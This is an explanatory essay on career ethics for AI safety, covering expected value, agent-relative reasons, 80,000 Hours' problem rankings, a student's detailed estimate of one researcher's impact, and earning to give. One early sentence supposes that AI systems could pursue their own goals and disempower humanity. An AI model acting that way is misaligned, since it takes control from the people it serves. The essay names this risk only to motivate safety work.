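# Expected value and other values in choosing a career in AI safety

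## The choice of career and the ideas behind it

The ethics of career choice is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with what work a person may or ought to do, and the reasons for preferring one job to another. It has become a practical subject for people who think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous. Many of them choose their work by estimating how much good each job would do. Others think the choice should also depend on considerations that these estimates leave out, such as refusing to take part in something they believe is wrong.

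Consider a software engineer of 34 who earns $300,000 a year at a technology company, gives a tenth of it to charity and thinks that AI may cause a catastrophe. The engineer and the figures are invented. Four options are open:

- stay in the job and go on giving $30,000 a year;
- stay in the job and give much more;
- leave for a nonprofit group that works on AI safety;
- join a safety team at a frontier AI company, that is, a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

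The frontier company raises a difficulty that the nonprofit does not, because the engineer's employer would be building the technology that the engineer fears.

AI safety work aims to make a catastrophe less likely. According to the *AI safety technical research career review*, technical teams work directly with machine-learning models to identify risks and develop ways of reducing them. This involves a lot of programming. For example, a researcher might devise a test of an existing system's safety and then carry it out. Companies, universities and nonprofits all offer such jobs, and Gertler (2026), in *Building the field of AI safety*, adds careers in communications, operations and strategy. 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives free career advice, offers several reasons for believing that the stakes are unusually high. It expects that by 2040, and potentially much sooner, AI systems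 will be able to do the most economically valuable intellectual tasks, from scientific research to running businesses. Such systems could help people stage coups or design extremely powerful weapons, or they could have goals of their own and disempower humanity to achieve them. At worst, humanity would go extinct or lose the ability to shape its future. Yet only a few thousand people work on the problem, compared with millions on conventional social issues. The argument also rests on a moral premise, because 80,000 Hours counts the welfare of future generations among the things that matter most. Someone who accepts the forecast but cares mainly about people now alive will still think the stakes are high, though not as high.

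### Results, probabilities and the difference one person makes

Consequentialism is the view that the right choice is the one with the best overall results, judged impartially. Its classic form is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who counted pleasure as the only good and pain as the only evil. Later consequentialists have also counted knowledge, friendship, freedom and other things as goods. Impartiality is the important part of the definition for choosing a career. An engineer's enjoyment of the work counts, but no more than the same amount of enjoyment in a stranger's life.

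Nobody choosing a job knows its results in advance, and consequentialists disagree about whether the rightness of an act depends on results that nobody could have foreseen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* illustrates the problem with Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes and the teenager dies. If actual results determine whether an act is right, Alice acted wrongly, although nobody should blame her. Many people find that conclusion absurd, so some consequentialists judge an act by its foreseeable or likely results instead.

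Expected value is the usual tool for doing so. It is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, then added up: with results worth *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the expected value is *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + …. An example in 80,000 Hours' *Expected value* compares two disaster rescues:

- a 10% chance of saving 100 people: 0.10 × 100 = 10 lives;
- a 20% chance of saving 50 people: 0.20 × 50 = 10 lives.

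By this measure the two rescues are equally good, even though one has a 10% chance of success and the other 20%. A 50% chance of saving 100 people also ranks above a certainty of saving 10, because it saves 50 people in expectation.

Expected value reasoning draws people towards AI safety because a very small change in probability can outweigh a great deal of certain good when the possible loss is large enough. About eight billion people are alive, so a job that lowered the probability of human extinction by one in a million would save about 8,000 of them in expectation, not counting future generations. The one in a million is made up, and nobody has measured what a single job contributes.

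A consequentialist need not calculate expected value before every decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that golfers do not calculate physical forces while planning a shot. Similarly, an investor who wants the highest total return may still do best by buying an index fund. In both cases the standard of success differs from the method for reaching it. 80,000 Hours treats expected value in much the same way. It seldom makes explicit estimates of the impact of different careers and relies mostly on rules of thumb, such as whether a problem is important, neglected and tractable. The objection that nobody could really calculate the value of a career is therefore weaker than it looks, because it applies to expected value as a method of deciding, which few people recommend, and not as a standard for judging the choice.

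Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, from 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and performs CPR. The bystander revives the injured person but, lacking training, permanently damages the person's spine. The bystander's tangible impact is a life saved, but the true impact is a spinal injury, because the paramedics would have brought about a full recovery. Similarly, the engineer cannot take credit for everything achieved in the nonprofit job, and has to subtract what the next-best applicant would have achieved there, as well as any donations that would stop when the engineer gave up the higher salary.

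### Reasons that refer to the person who acts

Many people think that results are not all that matters, and philosophers often illustrate this with a case called Transplant. Five hospital patients will die unless each receives a different organ. A sixth person, in for routine tests, has compatible tissue, and a doctor could secretly kill this person and use the organs to save the five. Most people find the idea abominable. A consequentialist might try to agree by counting a killing as worse than a death from illness. But if the five were dying because somebody had tried to murder them, killing the sixth person would reduce the number of killings, and most people still think it would be wrong. It seems to matter that the doctor would be the killer.

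Philosophers call a reason of this kind agent-relative: it refers to the person who acts, and so it differs from person to person. An agent-neutral reason contains no such reference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains the distinction, which goes back to Thomas Nagel, with a telephone call. Suppose that phoning a friend would make the friend happy. One principle that might lie behind the reason to call is this:

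- for any person *p* and any act *A*, if *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

Here the friendship is incidental. A call to a stranger who would enjoy it just as much would be equally worth making, so the reason is agent-neutral. The other possibility is that the friendship itself matters:

- for any person *p* and any act *A*, if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

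The condition now includes the letter *p*, which stands for the person acting, so the reason is agent-relative. Philip Pettit's test is nearly equivalent but uses no symbols. A reason is agent-relative if nobody can fully state it without referring back to the person whose reason it is, as with "he promised to do it" or "it is to the advantage of his children".

The engineer's reason for doing the work may be that it would lower the risk of a catastrophe. This reason is agent-neutral, since it applies equally to anyone else who could do the work, and from an impartial standpoint it makes no difference who does. An objection such as "I would be helping to build something I think dangerous" is agent-relative because it concerns the engineer's own part in the work. It may still apply even if the engineer knows that a stranger will build the thing anyway.

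Some consequentialists have tried to accommodate agent-relative reasons. They allow the doctor in Transplant to rank the world in which she kills as worse from her own position, even though an observer may rank it as better. Philosophers disagree about whether such a theory is still consequentialist. The impartial version of consequentialism creates problems for career choice because it treats who does the good as irrelevant.

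A non-outcome value is a reason for or against a choice that does not depend only on how good the resulting world is. One such value is integrity. The engineer may refuse a job at a frontier company because it conflicts with commitments that make up their moral character. The standard example is Bernard Williams's fictional chemist George, who must decide whether to take a job in weapons research, which he abhors. A second value is contributing in person, which could lead the engineer to prefer doing safety research to funding it. A third is the freedom to shape one's own life, which might justify staying in a job simply because the engineer loves the work and the life that goes with it.

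Consequentialists can account for all three indirectly, since people who act against their principles may become unhappy or do their jobs badly. To test whether a value counts in its own right, one has to hold the results equal or let them slightly favor acting against it. The philosopher W. D. Ross applied this test to promises, and thought one should keep a promise even when breaking it would produce slightly more happiness. Anyone who agrees accepts a reason that expected value leaves out, although how much such a reason can weigh against a catastrophe remains open.

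### From a duty of service to career advice

Philosophers were slow to apply these ideas to careers. The few who did mostly discussed whether a person is free to choose a career that is not altruistic at all, as MacAskill (2013) noted with some surprise in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. Norman Care took up the subject in a 1984 article, "Career Choice", and developed a strict position in later books. Kovac (2007), in *Moral Rules, Moral Ideals, and Use-Inspired Research*, reconstructs the argument from those books. Much of the world's population is destitute, the gap between rich and poor countries is enormous, and existing aid is plainly inadequate. In these circumstances, Care held, people who can both fulfil themselves and help others must put service ahead of self-realization in their most important decisions, including the choice of a career. On his view, people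 could give more room to their own projects if everyone were able to pursue a life plan, or if institutions dealt effectively with deprivation.

Kovac, a chemist, accepts the argument but treats Care's principle as an ideal for the profession rather than a rule, because scientists who think only of service may lose the funding and standing they need to be useful. This reasoning already resembles a calculation about results.

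Peter Unger went further than Care. In *Living High and Letting Die*, Unger (1996) imagines a senior professor of corporate law who could leave a fulfilling university post for a top firm, earn far more, donate most of the income to saving the lives of distant children, and still be modestly well off. Unger concludes that it is "seriously wrong" for many able academic lawyers not to make this exchange. He also argues that philosophers who are not yet well established should look for better-paid work, and that an older philosopher who stays may have to give up metaphysics for applied ethics and get little intellectual satisfaction from it. Unger requires the lawyer to earn a high salary and donate much of it, and the engineer already earns such a salary.

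*The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs* (Cholbi, 2020) calls this kind of demand maximalist. On the maximalist view, people are ethically required to choose their careers and jobs on the basis of what is best overall. Avoiding work that is wrong in itself, such as keeping the books for the Mafia, is not enough. The view does not favour any one kind of job. An engineer might dig wells in a poor country and a banker might donate large sums, provided that each is doing the most good available. Cholbi cites Unger as an example and rejects the view as too demanding. Care's principle, at least as Kovac reports it, is not quite maximalist, because it ranks service above self-realization without requiring as much service as possible.

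The debate became more practical with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to find the best ways of helping others. In 2011 Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill, two Oxford students close to graduation, were unsure what to do with their own careers. They presented their early ideas in a lecture that February. Several people in the audience decided to change their plans completely, according to 80,000 Hours, the organisation that followed within months. It was called High Impact Careers for about a year, according to the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. Its present name refers to the length of a working life, counted as 40 years of 50 weeks at 40 hours a week.

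At first 80,000 Hours strongly emphasised earning to give, taking or keeping a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. From about 2015 it moved towards direct work, jobs whose own tasks are meant to reduce a problem. It has ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, and in early 2025 it shifted most of its effort to AI. By early 2026 it had advised more than 7,500 people individually, and over 3,000 had reported a significant change of career plans that they expected to increase their social impact. Because this figure relies on people's own expectations, it is better evidence of the organisation's influence than of the good it has done.

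Care and Unger wrote about what people must do, whereas 80,000 Hours mainly addresses people who already want to do good and would like to know which job does the most. One can accept its ranking of jobs and still deny that anyone has a duty to take the top one. The organisation does not generally endorse doing harm in a career for the sake of higher expected value, and it also considers character, rights and loyalty to friends and family. Few people, then, urge the pure maximalist view on the engineer. The harder problem is how much weight a ranking by impact should have for someone who takes it seriously but also cares about other things.

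### Four answers for the engineer

Some people would advise the engineer to estimate, as well as the evidence allows, which option has the highest expected impact, and to take it. Advocates of earning to give share this concern with results but argue that a well-paid engineer may do more by funding other people's work. Those who put integrity first hold that the engineer should refuse a job that seems wrong, even when refusing does not improve the outcome. Others give weight to the engineer's own life, arguing that contributing in person is valuable in itself and that people are free, within limits, to choose how to live.

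These views differ on four questions. Would someone else do the work anyway? How far can an estimate guide the choice when so much of it is guesswork? Is there any value in wanting to do the good oneself, beyond wanting it done? If both kinds of value count, how should the engineer choose between a job expected to do more good and one the engineer could take with a clear conscience?

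## Choosing the job with the highest expected impact

The case for choosing a job by its expected impact starts with the people the work would help. Suppose one of the engineer's options would save ten times as many lives as another. If the engineer takes the lesser option, nine out of ten of the people who could have lived will die, and it makes no difference to them whether the engineer acted out of habit or on principle. Anyone can find this persuasive, consequentialist or not, if they think that saving more lives is better when other things are equal and that a tenfold difference outweighs most other considerations.

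Supporters of this approach believe that such differences are common. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* suggests that the choice of problem may be the biggest single influence on how much good a career does. By its scores, some problems are 10,000 times more effective to work on than others. 80,000 Hours thinks the real differences are smaller than that, because an extreme score may reflect a mistake, but still often very large. The size of these differences is also the main reply to the objection that nobody can estimate impact accurately. If one option is a hundred times better than another, two estimates that are each wrong by up to a factor of five will still rank them correctly. Intuition is less reliable here, because people tend to feel about as strongly about 2,000 deaths as about 20,000.

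Choosing a job matters more than most other decisions because a job takes up so much of a person's time and skill. Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, an earlier guide to careers in AI, adds that people are generally far better at their jobs than at anything else.

The engineer's work will probably make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens. Supporters accept this because several thousand people who each lower the risk by one in a million would together lower it by a few tenths of a percentage point. *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus* describes the organisation's move towards AI as a bet that might fail but was right in expectation.

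### How 80,000 Hours compares problems and jobs

80,000 Hours compares problems by three factors:

- scale: how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem;
- solvability: what fraction of the remaining problem a doubling of effort would solve;
- neglectedness: how few people or dollars already go towards it.

Multiplied together, they give the good that one extra person does:

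good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort ÷ extra person).

The middle quantities cancel. Neglectedness matters because adding one person to a field of 100 raises the effort by 1%, while adding one to a field of 10,000 raises it by 0.01%.

The factors vary so widely that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten, and adds the scores instead of multiplying. Suppose that AI carries a 1% risk of human extinction, that 1,000 people work on reducing it and that doubling their number would remove a tenth of the risk. The problem then scores 14 for scale, 6 for neglectedness and 6 for solvability, for a total of 26. That total corresponds to a one-in-a-million reduction in risk for each extra person, the same made-up figure that gave 8,000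 lives in the earlier example. 80,000 Hours advises against putting weight on such absolute figures and uses the scores only for comparisons. It is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another if their scores differ by at least four points, or a factor of a hundred, and treats a difference of three points or fewer as a close call. The scores also depend on how one defines the problem. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising area within global health.

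Personal fit can add as many as four more points. According to 80,000 Hours, the best performers within a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, so a mediocre researcher on the most pressing problem may do less good than an excellent one on the second most pressing. Fit matters less for someone earning to give, since a charity can use money equally well no matter who earned it.

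For comparing jobs, 80,000 Hours has a second formula, which the EA Forum gives as follows:

(role impact + career capital + supportive conditions) × personal fit.

Role impact is the good a person can do in the job itself. Career capital is the skills, connections and reputation that will help them do more later, and supportive conditions are roughly whether the job suits the rest of their life. Because fit multiplies everything else, even a prestigious job scores poorly if the engineer would do it badly. The formula is also the more useful of the two for choosing between the nonprofit and the frontier company, because both jobs address the same problem and so have the same scale, neglectedness and solvability.

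### The advice in 2026

Benjamin Todd's book *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, published in May 2026, updates a guide he first self-published in 2016. Publishers Weekly's review calls the book deeply researched and highlights its argument that "follow your passion" is misleading advice. Todd advises readers to "get good at something that helps others" instead. In an interview 80,000 Hours published the same month, he said that most of the book covers general methods people can use whatever problem they care about, and that the recommendations on AI take up a fairly small part.

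80,000 Hours is more direct on its home page, *We'll help you find a role that shapes the future*, where it tells people who want a high-impact career to "urgently consider" working on making AI go well. It ranks power-seeking AI systems first in its list of problems and extreme concentration of power second, ahead of engineered pandemics, war between great powers and factory farming, though it calls the ranking a best guess.

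80,000 Hours recommends other jobs besides technical research. Many of the organisations it surveyed, all of which it considers impactful, said they were short of people for operations, such as management, hiring and accounting. Todd also sees a great need for people in communications, policy and government, and thinks many could move into such work within a couple of months, even without a background in AI. The EA Forum summary of the interview suggests that candidates read for a short period, then talk to people at the organisations they want to join and ask what to do in the next three months to become a strong applicant. It also suggests applying widely and producing a piece of work to show employers.

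### One full calculation

*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) estimates the value of a single career in unusual detail. Hazem Hassan, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing between AI safety research and starting a company to earn money to give away. With help from the AI model Claude, Hazem compared the value of one new researcher with that of donations to charities recommended by GiveWell, an organisation that looks for charities that save lives cheaply. Hazem chose cautious inputs, hoping to find a lower limit that would persuade friends who doubt that AI is dangerous.

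The first input is the probability of an AI catastrophe. In a forecasting tournament that Hazem cites, 89 people with strong forecasting records put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and 80 experts put it at 3%. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers gave a median of 5%. Hazem used 0.75% and wrongly attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety.

Hazem next estimated the length of the career, assuming that safety research is useful only until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost all intellectual work. By then, on this assumption, either the technology has gone well or it is too late. With graduation in May 2029 and AGI around 2033, the career would last 3.6 years.

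A beginner also produces less than an experienced researcher. At Norwegian universities, the less productive half of researchers produced 15% of the output, which is 0.30 of the average output per researcher. Hazem counted each of the first two years as 0.30 of an average researcher's year, the third and fourth as 0.70, and later years as 0.80. The career therefore amounts to 2 × 0.30 + 1.6 × 0.70, or about 1.7 years of an average researcher's work, out of roughly 15,000 for the whole field.

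Whoever took the job instead would do some of this work. Hazem counted only 30% of it as a real addition and described that figure as a judgment call.

Hazem counted future generations as well as the living among the people at stake. The world has about 3.3 billion births per generation, and Hazem assumed a 2% chance in each generation that humanity dies out from some other cause. Dividing 3.3 billion by 0.02 gives 165 billion future people. Hazem also assumed a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would be permanent. Adding half of 165 billion to the 8 billion people now alive gives about 90 billion people at stake.

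The last step converts lives into donations. GiveWell's best charities save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500, and Hazem used $4,000. But if AGI soon ends global poverty, a child saved by a donation today might have survived anyway. If AGI kills everyone, the child gains only a few years. Hazem estimated a 28.5% chance that AGI ends poverty, in which case a donation keeps a tenth of its value, and a 0.2% chance that AGI kills everyone, in which case it keeps about 3%. In the remaining 71.3%, AGI has not yet arrived and the donation keeps its full value. On average a donation keeps 74% of its value, which raises the cost of saving a life to about $5,400.

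### Why each new researcher adds less than the last

The estimate also needs a figure for how much safety research lowers the risk. Hazem assumed that every doubling of the field's total research effort removes 5% of the remaining risk. This implies diminishing returns. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 takes 100 more, but going from 15,000 to 30,000 takes 15,000 more for the same proportional reduction in risk. 80,000 Hours expects most problems to follow roughly this pattern, because people take the best opportunities first.

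The effect of one researcher follows from this assumption. Let *R* be the risk of catastrophe and *E* the field's total effort in researcher-years. If each doubling of *E* removes a share *d* of the remaining risk, then after *n* doublings the risk is

*R* × (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

A researcher who adds a small amount *e* to the total achieves only a fraction of a doubling. The exact fraction is log₂(1 + *e*/*E*), which is very close to *e* ÷ (0.69 × *E*) when *e* is small, because the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69. For small values of *d*, the researcher therefore lowers the risk by about

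*R* × *d* × *e* ÷ (0.69 × *E*).

The field's total effort *E* is in the denominator, so a year of research is worth half as much once *E* has doubled.

This result is the researcher's marginal impact, or what one additional person adds. It can differ greatly from the average impact per person. Suppose a field grows from one person to 1,024, which is ten doublings, and each doubling removes 5% of the remaining risk. The field has then removed about 40% of the original risk, or 0.04% per person. The next person to join removes only about 0.004%. Someone who used the average to choose a career would overestimate their own impact by a factor of about nine.

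Jordan Taylor's 2022 table, the only earlier attempt that Hazem found, had this problem. Taylor divided the chance that safety researchers as a group would avert a disaster by the expected number of researchers, which gives the average per researcher. A reader objected that 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would have, and proposed counting in doublings instead. Taylor then added a correction to the table, though the reader expected it to make the results only somewhat smaller. Hazem later took the method of doublings from this discussion. Taylor's figures were higher than Hazem's mainly because they included many more future people.

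### Checking the sum

Hazem's stated inputs can now go into the formula:

- 1.7 ÷ (0.69 × 15,000) = 0.000164 of a doubling;
- × 5% = a fall of about 8 in a million in the remaining risk;
- × 0.75% = a fall of about 6 in 100 million in the probability of catastrophe;
- × 30% = about 1.8 in 100 million, after allowing for replacement;
- × 90 billion people = about 1,650 lives;
- × $5,400 a life = about $8.9 million.

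The published total of $13.6 million is further from the result of the stated inputs than it looks. Hazem also estimates that a single mid-career donation of $18.4 million would match the researcher's work. Since $13.6 million is 74% of that, it seems to be based on a cost of $4,000 per life, before the adjustment for AGI. It would then represent 3,400 lives, about twice as many as the stated inputs produce.

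Part of the explanation may be that Hazem used a reduction of 7% per doubling, the figure given in a comment under the post. One of the post's own tests supports this. Hazem reports that halving the probability of catastrophe lowers the required annual donation to about $2.5 million, and that also lowering the reduction per doubling to 3% brings it to $1 million. The second change would bring it to about $1.1 million from a starting reduction of 7%, but only to about $1.5 million from 5%. Even 7% yields only about 2,300 lives, though, and the stated inputs do not account for the rest.

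The gap does not affect Hazem's conclusion. Hazem found that a donor would have to give $5.1 million a year from graduation until AGI to match the researcher. The recalculation lowers this to about $2.5 million a year, still more than eight times the engineer's whole salary. But both figures are for a donor who gives to GiveWell's charities. Several readers pointed out that someone who thinks AI is dangerous enough to work on could give to AI safety groups instead, and might match the researcher with far less.

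The error in the first input matters much more. In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety wrote that the group had put the probability of catastrophe at 25% in 2022, and that 0.75% was lower than even its most optimistic member's forecast. Hazem could not say where the 0.75% had come from, but suspected that Claude had supplied it and Hazem had failed to check it, and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. Using 25% makes the result 33 times higher, which brings the recalculated figure to about $300 million and the published one to about $450 million. Hazem left the original text in place but now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The 0.75% can still serve that purpose, since it lies between the two groups' estimates in the forecasting tournament, but citing it as Samotsvety's forecast would be wrong.

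### The inputs that decide the answer

The table changes one input at a time in the recalculated sum.

| Change | Lives saved | Value in donations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,650 | $8.9 million |
| 0.38% risk of catastrophe | 840 | $4.5 million |
| 3% risk of catastrophe | 6,600 | $36 million |
| 25% risk of catastrophe | 55,000 | $300 million |
| 1% less risk per doubling of research | 330 | $1.8 million |
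| 10% less risk per doubling of research | 3,300 | $18 million |
| 0.2% risk per generation from other causes | 15,000 | $83 million |
| Only people now alive count | 150 | $0.8 million |

The probability of catastrophe has the widest range in the table, but many people have at least made forecasts of it. Hazem identifies two other inputs that strongly affect the result and have no empirical basis: how much doubling research lowers the risk, and how likely humanity is to die out later from other causes.

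Nobody has measured the first figure, because we have only one world in which to see whether an AI catastrophe happens, whereas a doctor can compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not. The 5% comes from a reader's suggestion of 5–10% in the discussion of Taylor's table. If today's research turns out to be irrelevant to the systems that eventually pose the danger, the right figure is zero, which makes the career's expected value zero too. The figure could even be negative if safety work sometimes does harm, which the calculation leaves out.

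Users of an earlier calculator, *How much does work in AI safety help the world*, enter their guesses for the total risk from AI and the share of bad outcomes that doubling the safety community would avert. One person in the discussion found it much easier to have intuitions about these quantities than about the chance that a single career prevents a catastrophe. The guesses may therefore be more consistent with one another, but they are still not evidence.

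The second input is just as hard to check, because it concerns humanity's survival over many generations, and it also includes a moral judgment. Anyone who cares only about people alive now can ignore the later risk, which reduces the result to about a tenth. The result is far larger for someone who expects civilisation to last very long, even if they know nothing more about AI safety research.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses a model in which returns also fall logarithmically, but an ideal workforce would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. With illustrative figures of 1,000 people in the field now and an ideal of 100,000, one extra career averts about 17 microdooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Hazem's inputs give 0.06 microdooms, before any allowance for replacement. The estimates differ almost 300-fold, mostly because the ideal workforce in the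 first model removes 20 percentage points of risk, while the total risk in Hazem's model is below one percentage point.

One or two sceptical beliefs can be enough to reject a career in AI safety, though Hazem argues that it would take many at once. The inputs to the estimate are multiplied together, so a single one close to zero is enough, and two moderate changes can have the same effect. Suppose that doubling research removes 1% of the risk and that only people now alive count, neither of which is an eccentric assumption. Hazem's graduate then saves about 30 lives, which is equivalent to giving $44,000 a year. The engineer could afford to give that much by staying in their present job.

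### A growing field and a shrinking career

Estimates of the size of the field vary, partly because people draw its boundaries differently. Hazem used a September 2025 count of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff at 113 organisations. An April 2026 comment under *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* puts the number at around 2,000. The figure of a few thousand mentioned earlier, which also appears in Qureshi's *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* (2026), covers more than technical safety work. If the field has 2,000 people instead of Hazem's 1,100, and its total effort is proportionally larger, the graduate saves about 900 lives instead of 1,650. The technical side was growing by about 21% a year, a rate that would double it in under four years.

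Timelines affect the estimate more. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Todd describes three scenarios. In the fastest, AI companies automate their own research within a couple of years and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030. Jack Clark of Anthropic has put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60%. In the second scenario, AI research isn't automated until the early 2030s, and in the third, progress stalls for perhaps several decades. Hazem's date of 2033 fits the second scenario, but it comes from a forecast made in January 2023, which the post originally misdated to January 2026.

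If AGI arrives at the start of 2030, a student who graduates in May 2029 would have time for about seven months of beginner's work, worth 0.2 of an average researcher-year by Hazem's method instead of 1.7. If it arrives in 2040, the total would be 7.3, although the rest of the field would also have had longer to work. The engineer could start in January 2027 and, by the same method and without any credit for experience, would complete 1.3 average researcher-years before 2030 and 3.6 before 2033.

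Todd thinks that young people, at least, need not act as if the fastest scenario were true. Some people conclude that everyone should, because the world would be least prepared in that scenario and each person's help would count most. But someone who has spent ten years rising through government may be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate, so a student may do better to build career capital and accept the risk of being too late. Todd thinks the best year for a person's impact depends on how fast their ability grows and how fast the value of extra help falls.

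By the falling-returns formula, if the field's total effort grows by 21% a year, a year's work is worth postponing only while the person's ability grows faster than roughly that rate. If there is also a 15% chance each year that AGI arrives first, a figure invented for illustration, ability has to grow by about 42% a year. Todd's range, a tenfold to hundredfold increase over ten years, works out to about 26% to 58% a year, so whether a student should wait depends on how exceptional the student expects to become. A 34-year-old engineer with a decade of experience is less likely to improve fast enough, and Todd advises people who are already established to concentrate on scenarios in which AGI arrives soon.

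## Staying in industry and giving money

Concern for results can also lead the engineer to keep their present job and pay somebody else to do the research. The idea is older than effective altruism, as John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, told his listeners in the 18th century to "gain all you can, save all you can, give all you can". According to 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give*, people who earn to give typically donate 20–50% of their salary and work in jobs they believe are morally neutral or better. The engineer gives a tenth and would have to give at least twice as much to fit this description.

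### The case of Sophie

MacAskill argues for earning to give with the example of Sophie, a graduate with two job offers. She could work for a charity as a doctor in a poor country for $50,000 a year, or take a lucrative job that pays an average of $150,000 a year and give away two thirds of it. Either way she lives on $50,000. MacAskill asks only which career does more good, and leaves open whether Sophie has a duty to choose it. He limits this argument to jobs that raise no strong moral objection of their own, such as many in engineering, and defends more controversial jobs separately.

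He starts with the pay gap. Sophie's $100,000 would pay for two charity workers, one to take her place and one more.

Donors can also give to any cause. The best health programmes in poor countries produce about 60 times as much benefit as the median programme for the same resources. A donor can choose the best, whereas a job-seeker is unlikely to find a vacancy at the right charity. Sophie would therefore save many more lives as a donor than as an employee of the median charity, even if she could give only half of what the charity would have paid her.

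His third argument is that a donor can easily switch causes, while it is hard to move a career from one cause to another. Over 30 years, Sophie should expect new evidence and moral arguments to change her view of which cause matters most. As a donor, she could then move her donations from poverty to green technology, for example.

To these MacAskill adds that the charity would have hired somebody else in Sophie's place, while whoever took the lucrative job instead of her would probably have given little away. He then multiplies. A typical graduate, he guesses, could fund two workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, where half of the good she did would have happened anyway:

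2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40.

Sophie would do 40 times as much good by giving. MacAskill considers these inputs conservative, but the factor of ten is a guess about a graduate who would otherwise work for a fairly ordinary charity. If Sophie can get a job at the charity she would have funded, that factor becomes one and the advantage falls from 40-fold to fourfold. If another donor would also have paid for half of the work anyway, it falls to twofold. If her donations also cover only one worker instead of two, the advantage disappears. The calculation also assumes that the charity can find workers as good as Sophie and that each costs no more than a $50,000 salary.

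MacAskill accepts that his conclusion would fail if everyone acted on it, because charities would still need staff. The better choice therefore depends partly on how many people are already giving and how many are looking for jobs.

### How much the engineer would have to give

The engineer has already settled on AI safety and would probably give to the same kind of group they might join, so MacAskill's factor of ten mostly doesn't apply. Research by the engineer and research the engineer pays for would lower the same risk, so several of the most uncertain inputs in Hazem's estimate, including the probability of catastrophe and the number of future people, affect both options equally. The cost of a researcher matters much more to the choice between them.

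The cost per researcher differs widely between the two sources below. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says that a few million dollars can fund dozens of people for several years. If $3 million supports 25 people for two years, each costs $60,000 a year. Luke Muehlhauser directs grants at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year and to fund dozens or hundreds of people. If $30 million funds 100 people, each costs $300,000, though some of the money may cover later years or other costs. The calculation below assumes $200,000 a year per researcher, including pay and overheads.

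On that assumption, the engineer would have to give $200,000 a year, two thirds of their salary before tax, to pay for one researcher as good as they would be. But matching what the engineer would add to the nonprofit takes less, as long as the nonprofit would otherwise hire somebody else. Suppose the next-best applicant would do a share *r* of the engineer's work, and that anyone hired with the engineer's donation would be as good as that applicant. By taking the job, the engineer adds 1 − *r*. By giving *D* dollars when a researcher costs *C*, the engineer adds *r* × *D* ÷ *C*. The two are equal when

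*D* = *C* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*.

| Next-best applicant, compared with the engineer | Yearly gift needed to match taking the job |
|---|---|
| 90% as good | $22,000 |
| 70% as good | $86,000 |
| 50% as good | $200,000 |
| 25% as good | $600,000 |

Hazem's guess that 30% of a new researcher's work is a real addition corresponds to the second row. The engineer's present gift of $30,000 does at least as much good as taking the job only if the next-best applicant is at least 87% as good as the engineer. If the engineer gives half the salary, $150,000, the applicant need only be 57% as good. In the second row, the larger gift would do 1.75 times as much good as taking the job, far less than 40 times.

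The formula also assumes that every dollar pays for extra work. If half the money replaces what another funder would have given, every figure in the table doubles, and even $150,000 is no longer enough in the second row.

The engineer can get some evidence about *r* by asking. 80,000 Hours suggests asking organisations one admires whether they would rather have, say, $30,000 a year or a new member of staff. In the discussion of *Meditations on careers in AI Safety*, a reader gave the same advice to a quantum-computing researcher who was choosing between a well-paid startup and a research post. The reader predicted that the research group would prefer the researcher to ten times the donation. If a nonprofit likewise preferred the engineer to $300,000 a year, it would be judging the next-best applicant less than about 40% as good. The reader's prediction was only a guess, though, and a group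 may answer with its own needs in mind and not the whole field's. A friend of the researcher thought that only people who can earn more than $1 million should earn to give.

### Why the advice moved towards direct work

In 2015 MacAskill wrote that only a "small proportion" of people should earn to give. The Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*, a critical commentary from the same year, reports that he described the earlier emphasis on it as a marketing strategy. He changed his mind mainly because effective altruist organisations said they lacked talent more than money, and because important ideas generally seemed to find funding. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Earning to give* gives the same reason. Both conditions raise the break-even figure, because a donation adds less when good ideas find funding anyway, and the next-best applicant is weaker when good applicants are rare.

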